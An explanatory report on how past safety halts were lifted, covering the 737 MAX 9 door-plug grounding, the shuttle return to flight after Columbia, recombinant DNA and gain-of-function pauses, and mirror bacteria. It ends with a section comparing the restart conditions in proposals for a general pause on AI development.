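On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 4,900 metres, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where a plane with more seats would need an emergency exit. Nobody died, and the crew landed safely. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of plug.

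This grounding lasted less than three weeks. The FAA had airlines inspect 40 aircraft and used the results to write an inspection procedure, which it approved on 24 January. Mechanics had to check the bolts, guide tracks and fittings of each plug, retighten the fasteners and repair any damage. An aircraft could return to service once it had passed. United and Alaska, the two US airlines affected, were flying theirs again within days.

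The restart condition could be this narrow because a mechanic can see whether a bolt is in place. Federal investigators reported in February that the plug had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held it. Workers had opened it to repair nearby rivets, and Boeing could find no record of the work. Inspecting other door plugs would reveal the same mistake in them, but not different mistakes elsewhere on the aircraft, and it would not show that the factory would make no more mistakes.

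When the FAA approved the inspections, it separately refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX until the agency was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems. This held production to 38 aircraft a month. The FAA audited the factory, put more inspectors there and tracked measures such as the hours spent on rework and the number of unfinished jobs passed down the assembly line. In October 2025, after further reviews of the production lines, it raised the limit to 42.

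Airlines could therefore use inspected aircraft while Boeing worked on the problem that had caused the fault. Separating the decision to resume flights from the decision to raise production is reasonable when inspectors can check each finished product and the remaining risk comes mainly from making more of them. The condition for raising the production cap was much less definite than the one for flying, because the FAA had not published a quality score that Boeing had to reach. But if raising the cap by four aircraft a month proved to be a mistake, it would be easier to reverse than removing the cap altogether.

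The door plug failure also shows that the 2020 clearance had established little about Boeing as a whole. The FAA had thoroughly examined the design of the flight controls, but the corrections to that design did not address whether workers recorded opening a panel.

### Columbia and the fifteen conditions

The space shuttle had no outside regulator like the FAA. NASA built and operated it with its contractors and also decided whether it was safe to fly. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing through the hole during re-entry.

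In August 2003 an independent investigation board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be completed before another launch. NASA's administrator had already set up the Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether the agency carried out the recommendations. In the group's *Interim Report* (2004), one member compared its role to that of a baseball umpire calling balls and strikes. The group did not judge whether the next flight would be safe, and NASA did not need its approval to launch.

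For each recommendation, NASA had to submit its interpretation, the action it had taken, evidence that the action was complete and the reasons it thought this was enough. The Return to Flight Task Group judged the plan and the implementation separately. In June 2005 it found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations, according to its *Executive Summary* (2005). These included better cameras to film the launch, a sensor boom to inspect the shuttle in orbit, and more training for the managers who oversee a flight. NASA had also redesigned the devices that catch the bolts when the booster rockets separate. Tests after the accident had shown that the old devices had a safety factor of 0.956, below the required 1.4. The old devices had not caused the loss of Columbia, but they could have caused another accident.

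The group found that NASA had not fully met the other three. The tank still shed debris that could cripple a shuttle. NASA had made the shuttle somewhat more resistant to impacts, but had dropped its long-term plan to strengthen the wing edges after President George W. Bush decided to retire the fleet by 2010. The group also concluded, by a slim margin, that the astronauts had no dependable way to repair damage in orbit.

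The recommendation on debris was ambiguous. The board had told NASA to "initiate an aggressive program" to eliminate all debris from the tank's insulation. Under a literal reading, NASA could comply by starting such a programme, even if debris kept falling. The task group read it as requiring NASA to eliminate any debris large enough to do critical damage. NASA objected that this was stricter than the original and closed all three recommendations through its own internal control board. The two sides disagreed about whether the recommendation required an effort or a result, and a condition that requires only an effort is much easier to meet.

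### NASA's reasons for flying

Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, said within days that he would consider a launch even if the task group found some conditions unmet. "Advisory groups advise," he told reporters (Harwood, 2005, *Griffin talks shuttle launch decision in first news briefing*). Programme managers had to decide and answer for the result. Griffin also argued that repairing a damaged heat-shield tile could make the damage worse, so the launch decision could not depend only on whether astronauts had a repair kit.

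In July, NASA (2005) set out its case in an addendum to its return-to-flight plan. Engineers had redesigned the part of the tank whose foam had hit Columbia, changed how workers applied foam by hand, and added a heater to prevent ice on a fuel line. NASA therefore expected no critical foam debris and considered the risk from ice acceptable. If something did hit the shuttle, the new cameras and sensors should find the damage. The crew could then shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle came, which NASA thought would take about a month.

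NASA also argued that it could verify some of the new equipment only in space. The clearest example was the repair techniques, which were supposed to be ready before a flight even though nobody could show by then that they worked in orbit. NASA described the first two missions as test flights. Covey agreed, telling Kestenbaum (2005), "You have to go fly to learn a lot of things."

This is a fair argument for a staged restart, and the inspection equipment and rescue plan made the first stage safer. But the task group pointed out that NASA had planned the flights as much to supply the space station as to test the shuttle. Sheltering the crew on the station was also a last resort that would have ended the shuttle programme, and the plan covered only the first two flights.

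### The task group's critics

Seven members of the task group thought the verdict of 12 out of 15 gave too favourable an impression. In their observations, published in August 2005 as part of the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) praised much of the engineering but wrote that managers had too often accepted "best effort" in place of a requirement. When it became clear that a task would not be ready, the programme declared it no longer mandatory.

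They gave the fuel tank as an example. Early computer models suggested that the shuttle's wing edges could withstand an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, or about 2,000 joules. NASA made this the limit for debris from the tank before anyone had properly checked it, and engineers modified the tanks to meet it. Tests on real wing panels then showed that the panels could reliably withstand only much weaker impacts.

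NASA next calculated the ratio of the impact the shuttle could withstand to the impact it might receive. At a ratio of 1, the shuttle would barely survive. In February 2005, most of the ratios were below 1 under worst-case assumptions. The next day, managers heard that the programme would use its best estimates instead wherever the worst-case ratio was below 1. The rules for an April review required engineers to classify a danger as "infrequent", rather than the safer "remote", if its best-estimate ratio was below 1.5. One part of the tank had a ratio of 1.1. During the review, managers announced that 1.5 was only a guideline. When asked whether the tank would change once the final results arrived, an official answered that "we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank."

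The problem with the change to best estimates was that managers made it after seeing the results. The change itself had some basis, because the worst-case models already contained safety margins and everyone agreed that all the worst conditions were unlikely to occur together. Griffin later had the programme estimate the probabilities of damage, which led it to abandon the ratios.

Crippen and colleagues also blamed the schedule. NASA kept setting launch dates a few months away and then missing them, so engineers chose solutions they could finish quickly. Several said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for more than two years. Crippen and colleagues thought the dates, which were meant to speed up the return to flight, had made it slower and more expensive.

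William Readdy, who had led the return-to-flight effort, objected that these members had rewritten their observations after the launch, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005). The members said they had written them all before the launch. Griffin had asked for the observations to be included so that NASA would not appear unwilling to hear criticism.

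### Known and unknown faults

Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later a piece of foam weighing nearly half a kilogram broke away from the tank and missed the shuttle. The next day NASA grounded the fleet again, as Harwood (2005) reported in *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*. Discovery returned safely.

The foam came from a ramp that smoothed the airflow over cables and pipes on the side of the tank. Engineers had considered the ramp after the Columbia accident and replaced the front three metres, but the foam came off further back. They had thought the design was sound, and the ramp's last known foam loss was in 1983. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, later said this foam had not been among the top risks expected for the flight. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," he said in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson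 in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005).

The task group had described this problem 18 months earlier. Its interim report traced the loss of Columbia to two false assumptions long held at NASA: that the airflow would carry foam around the edge of the wing, and that foam was too light to puncture it. Engineers could deal with those by removing sources of foam and adding cameras. The main challenge for NASA's managers was to build an organisation that would find other false assumptions.

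None of the 15 conditions directly tested whether NASA had changed its culture. The closest one required a detailed plan for reorganising safety and engineering oversight. The task group accepted the plan but gave a mixed verdict on the changes NASA had actually made. The investigation board had considered NASA's culture as much to blame as the foam, but it made no specific recommendation about how to change it, so the task group decided that culture was not a return-to-flight issue. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC put safety culture on the restart checklist, even though it had no clear standard for judging it.

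An organisation can't list faults it hasn't discovered, but outsiders can watch how it responds to doubts about something it believes is safe. Before the July launch, engineers knew that ice could break off the tank. According to Crippen and colleagues, Griffin had to intervene personally before managers would treat the ice as potentially critical debris and delay the flight to fit the heater. The programme had also accepted possible ice damage to doors on the shuttle's underside because earlier flights had not suffered serious damage there. NASA had reasoned about foam in the same way before Columbia. A list of completed repairs would not include this evidence about the organisation, which was available before Discovery flew.

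NASA worked on the foam problem for most of the next year. In its *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005), an internal team identified several possible causes and recommended more rigorous engineering to reduce "schedule pressure" on decisions. NASA eventually removed the ramp from the tank, but it flew the next mission without redesigning a set of smaller foam ramps that cover brackets on the tank.

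Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) reported that NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted in June 2006 against launching with those smaller ramps. Engineers had given the ramps the worst formal rating, "probable/catastrophic", which the safety chief explained as an even chance of catastrophic failure over 100 flights, or about 0.7 per cent per flight. Griffin overruled both officials. He argued that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could wait on the space station for rescue, and the two officials agreed that the crew could get home safely. Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned without serious damage, which would be expected on more than 99 flights in 100 at that level of risk.

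## How have halts on dangerous biological research been lifted?

Biologists have several times halted research before it hurt anyone, because they were worried about organisms they had just made or might make. There was no fault to repair, so people who wanted to resume had to show that the organisms would be less dangerous than feared, or that they could be contained in the laboratory.

### Recombinant DNA

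In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. They usually put it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign genes every time it divided. To carry the genes in, they used a vector, either a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so biologists worried that an escaped bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might settle in people.

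In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The moratorium was to last until biologists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the recombined DNA spreading. Either condition was sufficient, so work could resume with the hazards still unknown if containment was good enough.

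About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). They knew little more about the hazards than they had the previous summer. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The scientists still agreed that most recombinant DNA work should proceed, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Protection would be strictest at the start, and they would adjust it as they learned more.

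They described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth and safety cabinets for anything likely to make a spray. Moderate-risk laboratories kept air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, so that air leaked in rather than out. High-risk laboratories had air locks, compulsory showers, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. The two highest levels also required hosts and vectors that could barely multiply outside a laboratory.

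| Source of the DNA put into bacteria | Containment agreed at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Usually minimal |
| Species that do not normally exchange genes | At least low |
| Cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms, if they make nothing known to be dangerous | Low, with the safest available host and vector |
| Random fragments from warm-blooded animals | Moderate, with a weakened host and vector |
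| Animal viruses | Usually moderate, with a weakened host and vector |
| Highly dangerous microbes, or genes for toxins | Deferred |

The participants also deferred experiments with cultures of more than 10 litres if the bacteria could make something harmful. They required stricter containment for DNA from warm-blooded animals than for DNA from cold-blooded ones because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A scientist who had fully characterised a fragment and found no such virus could work with it at a lower containment level. Evidence about one piece of DNA could therefore justify relaxing the rules for that piece without settling how dangerous recombinant DNA was in general.

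The weakened bacteria did not exist yet, but the Asilomar statement predicted that they would soon be available and would make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Anyone who wanted to do the experiments that required these bacteria had to wait until somebody built them, and so had a good reason to help.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines. According to Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, announced them on 23 June 1976 after an advisory committee had worked on them for a year and a half. The guidelines ranked the containment provided by laboratories from P1 to P4, and by weakened bacteria from EK1 (the ordinary laboratory strain) to EK3. Scientists could sometimes use a lower-ranked laboratory if they used higher-ranked bacteria.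 Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

A system qualified as EK2 only if foreign DNA could survive outside special laboratory conditions in no more than about 1 in 100 million cases. *Appendix I*, from a later edition of the guidelines, applies this limit to phage particles that perpetuate a cloned fragment in conditions "designed to represent the natural environment". A laboratory could measure survival directly by putting a known number of bacteria in such conditions and counting the survivors. EK3 required the same result, confirmed by tests in animals or people.

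A litre of dense culture holds around a trillion bacteria, so at the permitted rate, spilling the whole litre could leave 10,000 bacteria carrying the foreign DNA. The test also did not measure what those bacteria would do. It was still a much better condition for restarting research than "adequate" containment, because two laboratories that disagreed could repeat the count.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built the first bacterium to pass. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile killed it. An early version had survived without one of the nutrients by coating itself in slime, so Curtiss disabled that ability as well. The NIH certified the strain in December 1976.

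### How the NIH relaxed the rules

Over the next few years, evidence emerged for relaxing the guidelines, much of it about the bacteria that carried the foreign DNA. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it had not colonised their guts. The meeting's chairman reported a consensus that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Some participants objected that this left open whether K-12 could pass the foreign genes to hardier gut bacteria.

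The NIH also directly tested one of the original fears. In a high-containment laboratory, its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that were fed or injected with the bacteria did not become infected. Some phage preparations with two linked copies of the viral DNA did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself.

New guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. A year later the NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. The evidence for K-12 was good, but for other hosts the NIH relied more on years of work without a known accident, which is weaker evidence because the laboratories had been working under strict containment for much of that time.

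The guidelines, though much amended, are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a successor that would extend the rules to all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October.

### Did scientists set their own terms at Asilomar?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Most people at Asilomar did this kind of research or hoped to. The organisers had also confined the agenda to accidental harm, which left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans.

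Berg and other defenders replied that the same scientists had called the moratorium, against their own interests and before the public knew of any danger. Journalists attended the meeting. The participants offered only interim advice until national authorities wrote their own rules, and the NIH considered public comments before it issued the American rules.

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked a board of residents, none of them in the field, to decide whether the work should go ahead. After months of hearings, the board said in January 1977 that it could, under the NIH guidelines and a few extra safeguards, including a city committee to oversee the work.

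Kennedy was right about who made the decision, and the narrow agenda was a real fault. But the terms were stricter than later evidence showed was necessary, and laypeople who looked at the same question accepted most of them. The more serious problem was limited coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, so a company using its own money could ignore them. The NIH also regulated the same research it funded. In 1978 the government responded to some of the criticism by adding more members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee and to the committees that oversee the work at each university.

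### The bird flu moratorium

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. On 20 January 2012, amid a dispute over whether journals should publish the details, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

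The 60 days were meant for discussion. When they ended in March 2012, several governments were still working on their rules, and the researchers extended the moratorium without setting a new end date. They lifted it on 23 January 2013, after just over a year.

The researchers ended the moratorium with a letter explaining that they had wanted time to describe the benefits of the work and laboratories' precautions, and to let governments and other organisations review their policies. They judged that these aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Laboratories could resume if they had the necessary approvals and facilities and their government had decided on the conditions for such research.

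Researchers in the United States, and those abroad who relied on US funding for the work, still could not resume because the US government had not finished its rules. It published them in February 2013. The rules required, among other things, that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature and that no safer method could answer the same question. Canada required its highest containment level for these viruses, while the United States accepted the second highest with extra precautions.

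Explaining benefits, describing precautions and reviewing policies does not require learning anything new about how likely the virus is to escape or how many people it would kill. The condition about governments was stronger because it required a decision from someone other than the researchers, but a government could meet it by making any decision at all. The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway. That is a reason to study the virus, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can do so safely.

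### The American funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, workers at US government laboratories found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, accidentally shipped H5N1 in a sample that should have contained only a milder virus, and may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. These accidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories avoid such mistakes, though none came from gain-of-function research, work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

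On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH identified 21 affected projects and later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

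The government said the pause would last until it had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. Scientists' estimates of the risk were very far apart. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, put the chance that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. The estimates differed mostly because the two sides disagreed about how far accident records from ordinary high-containment laboratories applied to a specially built one.

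The NIH paid Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks, and in 2016 the company produced a report of more than a thousand pages. Gryphon compared modified viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. It found that most modifications would add little risk, but a few could add a great deal, such as making a coronavirus as transmissible as seasonal flu. Gryphon could not confidently estimate the absolute chance of an outbreak, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The government could therefore tell which experiments needed the most scrutiny, but still did not know whether the riskiest ones were safe enough to do.

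The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework with eight criteria. A project had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, and the expected benefits had to justify the risks. There could be no safer method that would work equally well. The laboratory had to show that it could work safely and respond to an accident, and the researchers had to plan to publish their results responsibly. The type of grant had to allow continued government oversight. None of the criteria set a numerical threshold, so reviewers had to judge for themselves whether the benefits justified a risk that Gryphon had been unable to quantify.

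The agency funding a project referred it to the department only if it judged that the project was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In the first five years, the department's committee reviewed only three projects. It approved the first two, from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, in 2018.

The public learned of those approvals from a news report in *Science* in February 2019. The department had not announced them, and it would not release the reviews or name the reviewers, saying the documents contained confidential details of grant applications. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that outsiders could not check whether the committee had applied the criteria properly. This is a strong objection when a standard depends so much on judgement. Outsiders can catch a regulator breaking a published limit on failure rates, but they cannot tell from a bare approval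 how a committee weighed benefits against risks. The secrecy also made it hard to tell whether there were few reviews because few scientists proposed such work or because funding agencies were failing to refer it.

### The order of May 2025

In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

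The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. It covered any infectious agent or toxin that met its definition, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. The NIH ended its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended its other support for this research "at least until implementation of the new policy", according to the notice quoted on the University of Maine's *research compliance* page.

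The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy (Reason, 2025). The government issued one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the new rules, reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to make up so much of a list meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

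The policy did not end the suspension either. It keeps the suspension in place until funding agencies have published detailed guidance and set up a new review board (United States Government, 2026). The policy gives agencies 180 days for the guidance in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes for its researchers, still listed the guidance as something to watch for and the flagged projects as paused. If the longer period applies, the agencies have until 16 January 2027.

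Suspended researchers can do nothing to meet this condition, because it depends entirely on officials finishing the new rules. Any delay keeps the work stopped, whether or not it is dangerous. Projects will not restart automatically once the rules are finished. The NIH will then begin to process the flagged projects under them.

Those rules ban federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might fall under the ban, the researcher and a committee at the university must assess its risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment that keep it outside the ban. The new board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.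 The researcher has to persuade the board that the work is not prohibited.

The new board will be less secretive than the 2017 committee. It must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to them, which will give it some way to find projects that nobody referred to it.

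The ban's weak point is its wording. A footnote requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm to society, so two boards could agree on the facts and still classify the same experiment differently. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research altogether. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks.

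### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses one form of each almost exclusively. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has built one, and most estimates put the first at least a decade away.

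In December 2024, 38 scientists called on colleagues not to try to make mirror cells, a warning covered in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several of them had previously worked towards making such cells. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes have to fit a molecule to cut it up. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

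The 38 scientists said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This condition puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. It is stricter than the condition in Berg's letter because good containment does not satisfy it. The group concluded that engineered weaknesses like those Curtiss built into *E. coli* would not be enough, because a mistake or a deliberate release might be impossible to reverse.

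Biologists can gather much of the evidence without making a mirror bacterium, because mirror-image molecules react with each other just as the originals do. If ordinary *E. coli* can live on mirror-image sugars and amino acids, mirror *E. coli* could live on natural ones to the same extent. Researchers can also grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, which a mirror bacterium could use equally well. It would be strongly reassuring if the bacteria starved on the amounts available in blood or soil.

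Chemists can test the body's defences in the same way. Human tears and saliva contain lysozyme, a small enzyme that breaks open bacterial cell walls. Chemists can make a mirror version and add it to ordinary bacteria to learn whether natural lysozyme could break open mirror bacteria. They can also make mirror-image pieces of a bacterium's surface and see whether human immune cells react to them. None of these molecules can reproduce, so they would not spread after a spill.

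Such experiments test one nutrient or one defence at a time, whereas an infection involves many at once. They also test particular designs, and a mirror strain that starved in blood might survive if someone gave it enzymes for digesting natural sugars. Dismissing the danger would take far more results than confirming it, because the evidence would also have to cover strains that someone might build later.

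Since the warning, scientists have argued mainly about where to draw the line short of a living cell. One candidate is the mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could make long-lasting drugs much cheaper, but it is one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, described scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions, and in 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said almost everyone agrees that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. But the science writer Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing it was harder than this agreement suggests.

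The American policy of July 2026 is the firmest decision so far. Under it, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no federal money may pay for it. The policy does not mention work on mirror molecules, so the safer experiments could still receive federal money. The government did not adopt the scientists' condition about compelling evidence, or set any other condition for lifting the ban, but the White House science office must review the whole policy at least every four years. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to 虎嗅网.

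## What conditions have been proposed for ending a general pause on AI development?

Nobody has yet halted AI development across the whole field, but since 2023 campaigners, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed several halts that would bind every developer. They disagree considerably about how a halt should end.

### The open letter and PauseAI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released that month, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", a phrase the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted in a draft bill, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

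Laboratories and outside experts were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Independent experts would audit the protocols, but the letter did not make their approval a condition for resuming, so a laboratory could have started training again after six months with the protocols unfinished. None of the leading laboratories paused, so nobody found out how much the experts could have done in that time.

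PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a pause with no fixed length. Its formal proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for every UN member to sign a treaty against training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The limit covered any general model that had more than a trillion weights, took more than 10^25 operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) changed the scope to "the most powerful general AI systems" but kept the same restart condition.

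PauseAI proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would decide whether to approve each large training run and each release. It would base its decisions partly on red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model do something dangerous, though PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. The agency could allow some training runs while the general pause continued, which is PauseAI's reply to people who think that researchers can only learn to make strong models safe by building some.

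PauseAI has described the standard of safety in several ways. The 2024 proposal allows training if safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls in one place for "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, and in another for AI that is "provably safe". An agency could reach different conclusions depending on which standard it applied. Experts might agree that a method works long before anyone can prove it, or they might accept a proof as valid and still disagree about whether it covers the real danger.

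PauseAI is much clearer about what should happen if nobody ever meets the condition. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, may have no solution, and in that case PauseAI thinks nobody should ever train such systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that concern about AI could grow until all development became taboo, which would deprive humanity of its benefits. PauseAI's answer is to state clearly when development should resume, but this helps only if somebody could meet the condition.

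A long pause could also make the restart more dangerous. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who calculated that if chips keep improving at their historical rate, the same money will buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If a treaty then lifted every limit at once, developers could train far stronger models. PauseAI would therefore halt the relevant hardware improvements as well. Raising the limits in steps would also reduce the jump, even if hardware research continued.

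### Consensus and public buy-in

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also dropped the fixed term. It published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two minimum conditions for lifting the ban. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". A government could keep the ban for longer even if both conditions were met.

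The buy-in condition requires a form of consent, which a survey could measure. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the sponsors' own polling found 64 per cent support for their position and 5 per cent for the status quo. A survey about lifting the ban would need to describe a specific plan for building superintelligence, because people who accept the idea in general may not trust the company or government proposing to build it.

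It would also matter which countries' publics took part. A signatory writing in *The perpetual technological cage* wanted a global consensus because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. By that argument, American public support alone would not justify a restart. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, which is normal for a one-sentence appeal, but a law would need to specify this.

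### A treaty with no end date

The most complete draft of a general halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which other researchers call Plan S, sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

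It would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a training run just under the cap could produce a model that would take nine times as much compute today, which is close to PauseAI's limit. If this research were allowed, the halt would gradually end without anyone deciding to lift it.

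Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A cautious, globally monitored project exists to do the development.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a way to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

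The draft's clauses on duration, review and amendment contain none of these conditions. The agreement has no end date. Its Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, while other countries can only recommend changes. The council must hold a conference every three years to review whether the agreement is achieving its purposes. As written, the draft would therefore let the two governments lift the limits without meeting any of the four conditions, provided they both thought this served the agreement's purposes. Either government could also keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to agree.

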